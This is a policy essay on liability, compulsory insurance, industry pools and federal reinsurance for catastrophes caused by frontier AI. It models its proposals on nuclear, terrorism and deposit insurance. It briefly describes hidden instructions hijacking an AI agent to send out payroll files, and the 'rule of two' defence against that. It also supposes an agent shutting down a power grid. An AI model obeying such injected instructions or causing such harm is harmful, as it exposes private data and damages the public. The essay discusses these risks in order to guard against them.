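An explicit scheme may not replace the implicit guarantee, because people can expect the government to pay beyond the scheme's limits. American deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, in each category of account. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, more than 90 percent of its deposits were above the limit, and regulators protected all of them. They recovered the cost from other banks, but large depositors elsewhere learned that the limit might not apply to them.

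Trout cites research in which Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky (2011) compared the terrorism program with those in other developed countries and found signs of moral hazard among American insurers. But Trout also argues that the terrorism and nuclear programs reduced charity hazard by drawing in private insurance, so that private companies would bear more of a loss before anyone turned to the government.

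How a public scheme affects a developer's incentive to be careful depends largely on how much the developer would have expected to lose without it. Consider an uninsured developer with $60 billion that could cause $100 billion of harm. It thinks there is an even chance that the government would step in once it had paid $20 billion, and that otherwise it would lose everything. Its expected loss in such a disaster is $40 billion. If Congress creates a public layer that covers losses above $20 billion, the developer's loss falls to $20 billion and it has less reason to be careful.

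A layer that starts at $60 billion would raise the developer's expected loss from $40 billion to $60 billion, but only if the developer believes it won't be rescued sooner. If it still expects a 50% chance of rescue at $20 billion, its incentives are the same as before, although victims are sure of payment for losses above $60 billion. Congress could make the earlier rescue less likely by requiring developers to insure as much of the first $60 billion as private insurers will cover. Officials would then face less pressure to save the company, because insurers would already owe victims part of the money.

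## Applying nuclear liability rules to frontier AI developers

The Price-Anderson Act made reactor owners buy insurance and later made them insure one another. Two American proposals would put similar duties on frontier AI developers, so that taxpayers and victims bear less of the loss from a catastrophe. One takes its rules directly from nuclear law, and the other would make developers pay for disasters caused by their competitors.

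### Strict, exclusive and limited liability

In his 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposes that the developer of a frontier model should have strict, exclusive and limited liability for catastrophes involving the model, and that the law should require the developer to buy insurance against them.

Suppose a freight company builds a scheduling agent on a developer's model, and the agent shuts down a regional power grid, causing $10 billion in damage. Under ordinary negligence law, a factory that lost its furnaces in the blackout would have to show that someone was careless. The freight company would blame the model, and the developer would blame how the freight company used it.

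Under strict liability, the factory would still have to prove its losses and show that the model caused them, but not that the developer was careless. The developer could not escape liability by showing that it had tested the model well, though it could still argue that the factory wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it afterwards. Strict liability also gives insurers less to gain from legal maneuvers. In his 2025 article, Trout cites research on cyber insurers that helped customers avoid blame by hiring lawyers who buried damaging findings.

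Under exclusive liability, the factory can sue only the developer. The freight company owes the factory nothing, so it can use the model without insuring against this kind of catastrophe. As in nuclear insurance, this keeps one event from producing claims under several policies, which Trout expects to lower premiums and make more cover available to the developer. His rule resembles the Paris and Vienna conventions more than Price-Anderson's economic channeling.

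Limited liability caps what the developer owes for one event. Victims may get less after the largest disasters, but insurers and investors know the maximum a developer could owe. Firms that build on the model would probably pay less for it, since the cap lowers developers' insurance costs, much of which they will pass on to customers.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, also supports strict liability. Its model bill for US states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would treat frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity, like blasting or storing explosives. In a one-page case for strict liability (2026), the institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence about design, training and safety choices is inside the developers' labs. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defense of negligence, which he considers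 the common law's most general and flexible cause of action. Negligence is flexible enough to be useful for ordinary AI accidents, but it is a poor basis for a catastrophe fund because a developer that had taken reasonable care would owe the victims nothing.

### Compulsory insurance

A developer's own judgment is a poor guide to how much insurance it needs. The company that releases the most powerful model first may be the one that most underestimates the danger, which Trout describes as a form of the winner's curse. Such a company will also see little reason to buy insurance. A compulsory premium makes it pay this year for a remote loss that its managers might otherwise dismiss.

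In Trout's 2025 article, the mandate would apply only to the few developers at the frontier. Each would need about $2 billion or more of cover for specified catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, including biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure. A developer could not buy this cover from its own captive insurer, which would have little reason to challenge its owner.

Private insurers probably wouldn't sell this much cover. From conversations with them, Trout estimates that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for typical cyber insurance. At 8 percent, $300 million of cover would cost $24 million a year. Trout expects insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million.

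Even $2 billion would cover only 2 percent of a $100 billion loss, so the mandate is mainly meant to improve safety. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash for accidents. He hopes that an insurer with billions at stake would inspect developers and pay for safety research that competing companies neglect.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, think insurers are unlikely to price AI safety risks in a way that makes developers reduce them, according to a reply published by the Institute for Law & AI. Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to tell careful developers from careless ones. Insurers could still charge more for wider deployment and refuse cover to developers without particular protections, such as defenses against hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent. These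 measures would be crude, but a public agency would have the same trouble judging developers.

### Making rivals pay the remainder

A developer's insurance and assets may not cover the damage its AI causes. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the developer's competitors pay the rest. The proposal is based on state guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay the policyholders of a failed insurer.

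In the earlier example of a $100 billion disaster, a developer with $60 billion of its own and $20 billion of insurance left $20 billion unpaid. If four rivals had to cover that shortfall, they would owe an average of $5 billion each. Friedman would divide the bill according to riskiness, using a formula that might include computing power, revenue from AI and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Four rivals with risk scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10 would owe $8 billion, $6 billion, $4 billion and $2 billion.

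These inputs measure how large a business is better than how careful it is. A developer could lower its score by selling less, but not by testing its models for another month. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman 2025) compares the formula with the one the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation uses to charge banks. But bank examiners also rate how well each bank manages its risks, and no public agency has comparable ratings for AI developers.

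A developer might take less care if it expected its rivals to pay. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals would owe nothing until the developer had run out of money. He then weakens this condition, because a bankrupt developer might have been close to a safety breakthrough, and a foreign competitor might buy what remained of it. He suggests that the rivals' duty could instead begin once the developer had paid a fixed amount. If that amount were $30 billion, each rival in the example would pay $12.5 billion while the developer that caused the disaster kept $30 billion. He would limit the unfairness by treating the rivals' payments as loans that the developer had to repay.

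### A pool of five companies

Price-Anderson divides its $15 billion pool among the owners of 95 reactors, at about $160 million per reactor. If five frontier developers shared the same amount equally, each would owe $3 billion.

| Who can pay | Share per reactor | Share per developer |
|---|---|---|
| All members | $158 million | $3 billion |
| All but one | $160 million | $3.75 billion |
| All but two | $161 million | $5 billion |

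The table assumes that the remaining members make up any shortfall. Price-Anderson instead limits what each reactor's owner owes, so a default would make the fund smaller. With a limit of $3 billion per developer, one bankruptcy, most likely that of the developer that caused the disaster, would cut the AI pool from $15 billion to $12 billion.

The largest developers could afford these amounts. The owner of 20 reactors already faces a potential bill of about $3.3 billion. Zvi Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds on hand at $131 billion, about 35 times a $3.75 billion share. In mid-2025, Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller companies are much more exposed. Trout put the French developer Mistral's value at about $6 billion and its annualized revenue at about $30 million, so an equal share of the bill for another company's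 accident could have bankrupted it.

A bigger pool would be harder to fund, especially if the disaster caused AI share prices to collapse. Developers without enough spare cash would have to sell new shares at low prices. If a company's existing shares are worth *V* and it raises *R*, the buyers get *R*/(*V* + *R*) of the company. The table applies this formula to a company worth $300 billion, OpenAI's valuation in March 2025. It compares a $15 billion pool with a $100 billion one, each with four members left to pay.

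| Pool | Each member's bill | Stake sold at $300 billion | Stake sold after an 80 percent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $3.75 billion | 1.2 percent | 5.9 percent |
| $100 billion | $25 billion | 7.7 percent | 29 percent |

A $15 billion pool could therefore survive a severe crash, but it would cover only a small part of the losses that worry proponents. A $100 billion pool might fail, because investors would have to buy 29 percent of a developer in the worst week in the industry's history, knowing that all their money would go to victims of another developer's model. Cash on hand also overstates what developers could pay, since Anthropic alone has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. Google and Amazon, which would be members of the pool, are major investors in Anthropic, so if Anthropic failed, they could lose their stakes and then have to help compensate its victims.

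Spreading a $3.75 billion bill over five years would reduce it to $750 million a year. Victims would have to wait for the money unless someone lent it to the pool, and after a crash the most likely lender would be the government.

### A mutual owned by the developers

Developers could form their own mutual and start saving before a disaster, as reactor owners have. Trout and colleagues list such a mutual among the institutions that might cover the most extreme AI risks. Friedman thinks developers might create one voluntarily to protect themselves from residual liability. Trout is less confident, because retrospective premiums alone did not lead reactor owners to police one another. He would require insurance and threaten developers with a more expensive alternative, a pool that regulators force private insurers to join.

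If five developers each buy $2 billion of cover from a mutual at an annual premium of 8 percent, the mutual collects $800 million a year. If each developer has a 1 percent yearly chance of a full claim, claims average $100 million a year, so the mutual can save about $700 million a year on average and cover one full claim after about three years. It could then return money to its members or spend it on safety research. But a $2 billion claim in the first year would leave it $1.2 billion short without starting capital or reinsurance, and a flaw common to all five developers' models could cost it $10 billion.

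A mutual with five members therefore can't spread risk very far. It is better at sharing the cost of prevention. In the earlier example, a disaster at one developer left its four rivals with a $20 billion bill. If such a disaster has a 1 percent chance each year, their combined expected cost is $200 million a year. Inspections costing $60 million might halve the risk and save them $100 million. But each rival would save only $25 million, so none would pay for the inspections alone, whereas through a mutual they could pay $15 million each.

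A mutual could also lower standards if developers are liable only for negligence. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. Trout points out that an insurer covering a whole industry could therefore limit claims by keeping normal practice undemanding. Strict liability mostly removes this incentive, which makes it more important if all the developers have the same insurer.

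### Asking competitors to police one another

Many reactor owners sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by sharing safety lessons. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and a thorough inspection could reveal how a rival trains its models. A developer might even profit from a rival's collapse if, for example, it owed $5 billion afterward but won customers worth more than that.

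Proponents have a partial answer. Trout argues that one AI disaster could damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power's. Friedman notes that large law firms jointly own mutual insurers despite competing fiercely. He also suggests third-party audits and an explicit antitrust exemption for safety agreements. Law firms are a weak comparison because malpractice claims are common enough for a mutual to learn from and usually small enough for it to survive.

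An antitrust exemption would be dangerous if the mutual were the only seller of compulsory insurance, because a startup would need its competitors' permission to operate. In his 2024 paper, Trout suggests regulating premiums to prevent a monopoly insurer from abusing its position. A legislature should also give newcomers a right to join the mutual on published terms.

### Harm caused by a deployer or a criminal

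Exclusive liability is hardest to defend when a company other than the developer behaved badly. Trout argues that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and that deployers have less influence as models become more autonomous. This argument is reasonable when an agent fails unexpectedly, but weaker when a deployer, such as a freight company, switched off a safeguard to save money.

Other proposals would treat this case differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would allow joint and several liability across the companies that build and supply an AI system, so a victim could collect the full amount from any company a court holds liable. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would shield developers from tort claims over users' misuse in exchange for joining a private oversight scheme. The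 table shows what could happen after the freight company switches off the safeguard.

| Rule | Whom victims could collect from | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive developer liability | The developer and its insurer | The freight company has little to lose |
| Joint and several liability | Either company, if both are liable | One event can use up several insurers' capital |
| Shield for user misuse | The freight company | It probably can't pay $10 billion |

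A legislature could keep the single claim against the developer and let the developer's insurer recover money from a reckless deployer. Victims would not have to wait for that dispute to end, and deployers would still have a reason to be careful.

Victims can rarely recover money from a terrorist, so the developer, the public or the victims themselves must bear the loss. Making the developer pay gives it a reason to screen users and block dangerous requests. But Trout acknowledges that insurers have trouble reducing losses from deliberate crime, partly because criminals change their methods. A mutual might therefore be worse at preventing AI-assisted attacks than accidents, even though such attacks are among the main reasons to create one.

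### Proving that the model caused the harm

Investigators can trace radiation to a damaged reactor, but if a terrorist releases a pathogen after consulting an AI model, a court has to decide whether the attack would have succeeded without the model. The terrorist may have used three developers' models and a textbook. Strict liability doesn't settle whether a model's help was necessary, and exclusive liability is difficult to apply when several developers contributed.

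Both proposals depend on whether courts would hold developers liable. Friedman acknowledges that if courts rarely do, developers' rivals will have little reason to fear sharing the cost. Trout thinks that unless the law changes, developers are unlikely to be liable for many harms that emerge from large numbers of interacting AI agents.

Better records would help establish whether a model contributed to an attack. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that many AI labs disclose too little about their safety measures, testing and governance for outsiders to verify safety claims or assign liability. A legislature could require developers to preserve records of dangerous requests, and presume that a model contributed to an attack if the records show that it gave substantial help. The developer could then try to prove otherwise. But such records don't exist for a model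 that the attacker ran on a private computer.

### Developers outside the scheme

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Unlike a reactor owner, who can shut down a dangerous plant, these developers can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Someone else may also have retrained the model to remove its safeguards. Neither Trout's 2024 paper nor Friedman's articles address this problem. Holding the original developer liable is defensible, since it chose to publish the weights. But insurers could not monitor the users and might refuse to cover the model at any price. Compulsory insurance would then amount to a ban on publishing the most capable models, which a legislature should vote on openly if it wants one.

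American reactors are in the United States and need a federal license, but a Chinese AI model can cause harm in Ohio even if its developer has no American assets. Exclusive liability could then leave victims worse off, because they could not sue the American company that used the model and might never collect from its developer. The rule should therefore protect only customers of developers that carry the required insurance, which would also give American businesses a reason to choose insured models.

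Even a pool of domestic AI developers would need an agency to decide which companies belong and to penalize those that don't pay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can revoke the license of a reactor owner that refuses to contribute, but no American agency licenses frontier models. Friedman warns that a safety rule based on a fixed number of parameters could soon miss smaller models that are dangerous, and a parameter threshold for membership in his scheme would have the same problem.

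Proponents hope that developers and insurers can do much of the work of a slow-moving regulator. The nuclear industry's experience gives this limited support, because a regulator backed the industry's self-regulation. Trout cites research arguing that the constant threat of stricter rules helped sustain that self-regulation.

### The argument over a cap

Supporters of a cap argue that it makes catastrophe insurance possible, which is true if developers must insure everything they could owe, because no insurer will accept an unlimited amount. A requirement to buy $2 billion of insurance could work without a cap, because every policy has its own limit. The insurer would owe at most $2 billion, whether the law capped the developer's liability at $20 billion or not at all.

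Trout's case for a cap well above what a company can pay depends on how rich the developer is. He suggests a cap much higher than about $200 billion would not make developers more careful. The table shows how much victims would receive after a $300 billion disaster if the developer had $20 billion of insurance and no other creditors.

| Developer's own funds | No cap | $200 billion cap | $50 billion cap |
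|---|---|---|---|
| $131 billion | $151 billion | $151 billion | $50 billion |
| $400 billion | $300 billion | $200 billion | $50 billion |

The $200 billion cap changes nothing for a developer with Anthropic's reported funds, but it lets a richer developer keep $100 billion that would otherwise go to the people it harmed. Some technology giants may now be that rich, so a single dollar cap can't satisfy Trout's condition for every developer. Congress could set each cap as a multiple of the developer's assets, though it would have to update the figure often.

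Trout expects a higher cap to reduce how much AI developers build and deploy, without making them more careful. He treats this as a drawback, but building less would sometimes be the right decision. If a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $20 billion. A developer with a $200 billion cap has to count at most $2 billion of that, so it might release the model for a profit of $5 billion. In his later article, Trout concludes that competition is plausibly making developers deploy too much, which gives this objection some support. Abolishing the cap would not solve the problem, though. A developer with $131 billion can't lose more than that, so it would count only about $1.3 billion of the expected harm. To make it count more, the government would have to charge for the risk before release.

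Under Price-Anderson's original cap, victims lost part of their claim but were guaranteed the full capped amount. With a $200 billion cap and $2 billion of compulsory insurance, only 1 percent of the capped amount would be guaranteed, and the rest would depend on the developer's finances after the disaster. Congress could guarantee the full amount by lowering the cap, which would let rich developers keep money they could have paid to victims, or by adding public money above the private layers.

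## Federal reinsurance for AI and its safety conditions

Congress could add public money above the private layers by reinsuring the companies that insure AI developers, and require safety measures in return. The terrorism program doesn't require such measures from the businesses it helps protect. Recent proposals for AI generally would require them, but they differ on which losses the government should cover.

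### Four designs

Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* (2025) would require frontier developers to buy private liability insurance, backed by an industry pool and federal reinsurance. Henson's *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025) adapts the Price-Anderson Act to AI used in fields such as health care and transport. Trout and colleagues sketch a layered insurance scheme for catastrophes involving frontier models. CSIS proposes a similar scheme that Congress would prepare now but activate later.

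| Design | Layers, from the bottom up | Who takes part and who runs it | What Congress would have to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stetler | Private liability insurance, an industry pool for recurring losses, federal reinsurance for extreme events | Developers must insure, the industry runs the pool, and an existing federal agency handles the reinsurance | Where recurring losses end and extreme ones begin |
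| Henson | Government-backed insurance on the Price-Anderson model | AI-enabled products such as medical risk tools and self-driving cars, with dedicated oversight | Whether everyday accidents should share a fund with catastrophes |
| Trout and colleagues | Private insurers, a mutual owned by developers, the government | Frontier developers, with no agency named | Dollar amounts, and whether developers must join |
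| CSIS | Private retention, an industry-funded pool, federal capacity above both | Developers and insurers, with an official whom Congress names to certify events | Dollar amounts, and whether developers must buy cover |

Unlike the nuclear pool, Stetler's would absorb smaller losses that recur, which private insurers already handle well. Suppose one developer causes $50 million of such claims a year and four others cause $5 million each. If they split the $70 million equally, each pays $14 million, so the careless developer saves $36 million at its rivals' expense. Charging each developer for its own claims would prevent this but would make the pool little more than an ordinary insurer.

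Henson's examples also mostly involve separate injuries, such as a hospital's risk software misjudging one patient or a self-driving car hitting one pedestrian. Public cover for such cases would do more to address the shortage of ordinary AI insurance, which private companies may be able to fix themselves, than the shortage of catastrophe cover.

CSIS interprets Trout and colleagues' diagram of an insurance tower as showing roughly $500 million of private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Trout and colleagues call the tower's proportions illustrative, and the amounts are close to the $500 million and $13 billion they give for nuclear power. The amounts are therefore probably based more on the nuclear figures than on any estimate of AI losses.

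CSIS thinks the precise figures matter less than having industry pay before the government does, but they matter a great deal when the developer is rich. In the example of a $100 billion disaster, a developer with $60 billion might pay the first $500 million and another $4 billion as its fifth of a $20 billion pool. The government would pay $79.5 billion while the developer kept $55.5 billion. A public layer for frontier developers should start well above $20.5 billion, or let the government recover money from the developer afterwards.

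CSIS and Trout and colleagues both describe the government as backing the nuclear pool, although Congress has promised only to consider paying. A bill that copied Price-Anderson's wording for large reactors would create no federal layer of coverage, so the drafters would need to add a duty to pay, as Congress did for terrorism losses.

Another weakness of reinsurance is that the government's customer is the insurer, not the developer. An insurer that wants to keep a large client may enforce the government's conditions leniently, especially if the Treasury would bear most of the loss. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government sell cover directly to developers at a risk-based price, and that any developer training a model above a certain "effective compute" be required to buy it. Effective compute is the number of calculations used in training, multiplied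 by a factor for algorithmic efficiency. Direct cover would give the government more control over developers, but the government would also have to do the underwriting, and no agency has staff with experience in it.

### Collecting data before promising money

CSIS warns that a backstop created before anyone has loss data would be "authorized in the dark". CSIS would start with a database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards.

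Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily, as pilots do through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA receives tens of thousands of these reports a year and removes identifying details, and people who file them get some protection from penalties. For severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure, CSIS would make reporting compulsory and keep the reports out of lawsuits. Keeping them out could encourage honesty, but the protection should not cover a developer's original records, because victims may need them to prove what the model did.

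Under the CSIS proposal, state insurance regulators would compile a national map of AI exclusions. Each regulator sees only the filings in its own state, so Congress cannot easily tell which losses have become uninsurable. CSIS also wants a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI losses, excludes them or leaves the question open. In 2020, the insurance market Lloyd's of London began requiring its members to do something similar for cyber losses. A policy that leaves the question open can be expensive for the customer. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

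The map would be cheap and would help Congress decide what to cover. The case for waiting for incident data is weaker, because routine incidents reveal little about catastrophes. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent, a complete ten-year record will contain none about 90 percent of the time, compared with about 99 percent of the time if the yearly chance is 0.1 percent. Congress would struggle to tell these cases apart, although the right premium is ten times as high in the first. Reports of near misses, such as an attack that a developer stopped at the last moment, would help more.

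A government can also collect data while a backstop is in force. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* points to the terrorism program, which gathers information from insurers through annual data calls. Congress could set a start date for the federal layer and use the data to revise its terms. Without a start date, officials could keep delaying the program to wait for more data.

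CSIS adds that if private insurers prove able to cover AI, the backstop would cost nothing because it would never pay out. Taxpayers would lose no cash in that case, but free protection has value to developers from the day Congress grants it. This protection could also discourage private reinsurers from offering the same cover, as the terrorism program almost certainly does within its federal layer.

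### China's technology insurance

China's government is using insurance mainly to speed up the adoption of AI. On 2 March 2026, four agencies issued 20 guidelines on technology insurance, according to CSIS. The guidelines made AI a priority for specialized insurance policies and dedicated risk reserves, along with quantum technology, nuclear fusion and several other fields. The first pilot zones are the regions around Beijing and Shanghai and the Greater Bay Area in the south.

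A reserve has one clear advantage over the American terrorism program, because money set aside before a disaster is available immediately. But the AI policies CSIS describes cover modest risks. The state-controlled insurer PICC covers claims that AI-generated content infringed a copyright, misused someone's likeness or damaged a reputation. CSIS reports that technology insurance premiums grew about 44 percent in 2025, compared with 7.4 percent for the whole industry, but advises caution about the statistics. Fast growth in such policies is little evidence of whether China could compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

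CSIS argues that Chinese companies therefore avoid the shortage of cover that American ones face. Whether they do depends on how large the reserves become and what they pay for. The guidelines are better evidence that a government can direct insurers toward a technology it favors than that it can make the technology safer.

### What developers might have to do

An American backstop could require independent audits, incident reports, security standards and evaluation results.

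An audit checks whether a developer's stated safeguards exist and work. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that House members released in June 2026, would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed auditor within a year of enactment and again every six months. The auditor would see unredacted records, assess the developer's safety framework and report any serious weakness.

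Incident reports would show the government when a risk was growing. Illinois already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. But developers that search harder for problems will report more of them, so if each report raised their premiums, developers would search less. An agency that both receives reports and sets premiums should therefore charge more for hiding an incident than for reporting one.

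Some security standards are specific enough for an auditor to check quickly. Trout and colleagues describe a "rule of two" for AI agents, which allows an agent at most two of three powers: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and sending messages or making important changes. Under this rule, an agent that reads strangers' emails and can open payroll files cannot send those files to anyone, even if an email contains hidden instructions to do so. Rules like this go out of date quickly, so a statute should set the goals and let an agency update the tests. AIUC's standard, which its customers must meet to get insurance, requires new technical tests every quarter.

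Evaluations measure what a model can do and how often its safeguards fail. Private testers cannot safely or legally check some things, such as whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government share summary scores from its classified tests with insurers. Apart from money, these scores may be the most useful thing the government could contribute, since no insurer could produce the same information.

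### Who should check

The CSIS proposal would rely on independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that a government licenses to audit AI systems. A 2026 Connecticut law allows up to five of them in a pilot starting in July 2027. The state will set the outcomes it wants, and the organizations will write the technical tests. Under the federal draft, a center within NIST with a budget of $100 million a year would license auditors.

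The nonprofit Fathom developed this model and paid for the CSIS paper. The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own auditors, as banks chose and paid the agencies that rated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the rating agencies had no supervisor, whereas the new auditors would need a license and could not own shares in the companies they check.

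This reply is only partly convincing. American regulators had officially recognized the main rating agencies since the 1970s, and a 2006 law gave the Securities and Exchange Commission power to supervise them. A licensed auditor may still worry that a strict report will lose it the next contract. The agency that runs the backstop could remove that worry by choosing the auditor and billing the developer.

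The government needs its own right to inspect compliance with the safety conditions. Insurers could also check, since their own money is at stake, but an insurer that owes $500 million of a $100 billion loss has little reason to care about the rest.

### Why voiding cover punishes the victims

Insurance for catastrophic harm to other people should pay out even when the customer has broken the terms of the policy, although insurers often refuse to pay in such cases. Suppose a developer skips a required evaluation and its model then causes $100 billion of damage. The developer has $60 billion of its own and $20 billion of insurance, and the public layer starts at $80 billion. If the public layer refused to pay, the victims would be left $20 billion short.

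| | Cover stays in force | Breach voids all cover |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | $60 billion | $60 billion |
| Insurers pay | $20 billion | Nothing |
| Government pays | $20 billion | Nothing |
| Victims go without | Nothing | $40 billion |

The developer loses everything in both cases, so the threat of losing cover gives it no extra reason to run the evaluation. The entire penalty falls on people who had no say in that decision. British law avoids this in compulsory motor insurance. An insurer must generally pay the person a driver injured even if the driver broke the terms of the policy, and can then try to recover the money from the driver.

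A right of recovery would work well against a developer that still had money, but it would be worthless once a disaster had bankrupted the developer. If the public layer started at $25 billion, the government could take the remaining $55 billion from a developer that had broken the conditions, while a careful developer would keep that money. Victims' unpaid claims should come before the government's.

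Penalties therefore have to start before a disaster. Under the federal draft, developers would pay up to $1 million per violation per day. At the maximum rate, a year-long violation would cost $365 million, which is 73 percent of revenue for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue but less than 1 percent for one with $50 billion. Premium increases could instead grow with the developer's risk. For serious breaches, the agency could refuse to cover the developer's next model while keeping its released models insured. If the law made cover compulsory, the developer would have to fix the problem before releasing anything new.

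### The SAFETY Act

Congress has previously rewarded companies for passing a safety review. In the SAFETY Act of 2002, it offered legal protection to sellers of antiterrorism technology, such as bomb detectors, who feared ruinous lawsuits if a product failed during an attack. If the Department of Homeland Security approves a seller's evidence that its product works, the seller's liability after a terrorist attack cannot exceed the insurance the department requires it to carry. Sellers whose products pass a stricter review get a further defense, which victims can overcome only by proving fraud or willful misconduct in the seller's application.

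Companies have used the Act widely, so legal protection can evidently persuade them to accept a review. It is much less clear whether the reviews prevent harm, and courts have barely tested the protection. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, MGM Resorts claimed protection because its security contractor had an approved service. It settled for up to $800 million before a court ruled on the claim.

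CSIS treats the Act as a precedent for AI and considers an Ohio bill the best example of a mature verification law. Under the bill, which was still in committee in August 2026, courts would presume that a verified developer is not liable for the type of harm its auditor checked for. A victim could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer had committed intentional misconduct, misled the auditor or concealed a risk it later discovered.

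Combining this protection with federal reinsurance could leave victims with nothing. Suppose a verified developer follows every rule and its model still causes $100 billion of damage. The developer is not liable, so its insurer owes nothing, and neither does the government, which promised only to reimburse the insurer. A legislature should instead reward verified developers with cheaper public cover and leave victims' claims intact.

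### Deposit insurance

Deposit insurance offers a better model for linking price to safety. For nearly 60 years, federal deposit insurers charged all their members the same rate per dollar of deposits, no matter how recklessly they lent. More than 1,000 institutions failed in the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s, costing taxpayers well over $100 billion. Flat premiums were only one cause, but they allowed insolvent institutions to attract insured deposits and gamble with them without paying a higher rate.

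In 1991 Congress ordered the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to base its premiums on risk, and the FDIC began doing so in 1993. It sorted institutions into nine groups by capital and examiners' ratings. Rates ran from 23 to 31 cents per $100 of deposits, so a bank with $10 billion of deposits would pay $23 million in the safest group and $31 million in the riskiest.

The FDIC charged weaker banks more without having to predict which ones would fail, and an AI agency could likewise begin by sorting developers into a few broad risk groups. But the riskiest banks paid only about a third more than the safest, although they were probably many times more likely to fail. After the insurance fund reached its target, political pressure led to a 1996 law that stopped the FDIC from charging the safest banks, and for about a decade more than 90 percent of institutions paid nothing. AI developers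 would surely ask for a similar exemption after a few years without a disaster.

The FDIC can also punish a bank without punishing its customers. If it ends a bank's insurance, existing deposits stay covered for six months to two years. An AI agency could likewise temporarily keep coverage in place for people harmed by models that a developer released before losing its insurance.

### What cyber insurers failed to do

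A backstop law could let private insurers set the safety conditions, since they would lose money if they chose badly. Cyber insurers had the same incentive, but their record is discouraging. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) draw on that record in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* to argue that making developers liable may not be the best way to promote safety.

Trout and colleagues are more hopeful, but they concede much of the evidence. Cyber insurers relied on yearly questionnaires, which customers often answered wrongly. They didn't share claims data until 2021, when major insurers formed a company to do so. They also competed for customers by accepting weak security. If insurers had agreed earlier to require basic protections, such as two-factor authentication, they might have reduced the surge in ransomware losses in 2020 and 2021. CSIS similarly concludes that insurers never developed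 a reliable way to check what customers did, even as the market matured.

The case that insurers nonetheless helped rests on two comparisons by Trout and colleagues. In one, based on a survey of German businesses, cyber losses rose about 70 percent over four years among insured companies, compared with 250 percent across the economy. But companies that buy cyber insurance may already care more about security, so insurers may not have caused the difference.

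The other comparison uses loss ratios, which are claims divided by premiums. In 2019, the gap between the quarter of cyber insurers with the lowest ratios and the quarter with the highest was 53 percentage points. It widened to 74 points in 2020, as ransomware spread. Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to better selection of customers and better safety advice. But sorting insurers by their results will produce a gap even if they differ only in luck, and an insurer can lower its ratio by raising its prices. Evidence that the same insurers did well year after year would be more persuasive.

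Medicine is a stronger example of what shared data can do. American anesthesiologists and their malpractice insurers began pooling closed claims to find out what was killing patients. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices got premium discounts of 15 to 25 percent. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better equipment would have saved some of those lives anyway. The project also drew on a steady supply of similar claims, which AI insurers might have for faulty customer service agents but will not have for engineered pandemics.

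In a reply published by the Institute for Law & AI, an AIUC employee agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that many things would have to go right, but sees considerable room for insurers to reduce harm. Both sides want better incident data, so their disagreement is narrower than it looks. According to CSIS, Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require this data in a standard form instead of waiting for insurers to collect it. Their later post, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), contrasts a California law that makes large AI companies report their risks and safeguards with an earlier bill that focused on liability. On this evidence, Congress should write the main conditions into the backstop law and treat any further pressure from insurers as a bonus.

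### Setting a premium without a loss history

Insurers normally set prices from past claims. Trout and colleagues propose using tests of the AI system in their place. Their formula is

premium = (*S* × *P* × *U* × *a* × *b* × *c*) / (1 − *m*)

where *S* is the average cost of a failure, *P* is the chance of a failure each time someone uses the system, and *U* is the number of uses. The factors *a*, *b* and *c* adjust for the system's design, the industry it works in and the danger of correlated losses, and *m* is the insurer's profit margin.

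Suppose a company's AI agent makes 5 million payments a year. In tests, it sends 1 payment in 100,000 to the wrong account, at an average cost of $20,000. The insurer would therefore expect 50 failures a year, costing $1 million in total. If the three adjustments are 1.2, 1.5 and 1.3, and the profit margin is 10 percent, the premium is $2.6 million. The adjustments are partly guesswork, but the insurer can correct them as claims arrive.

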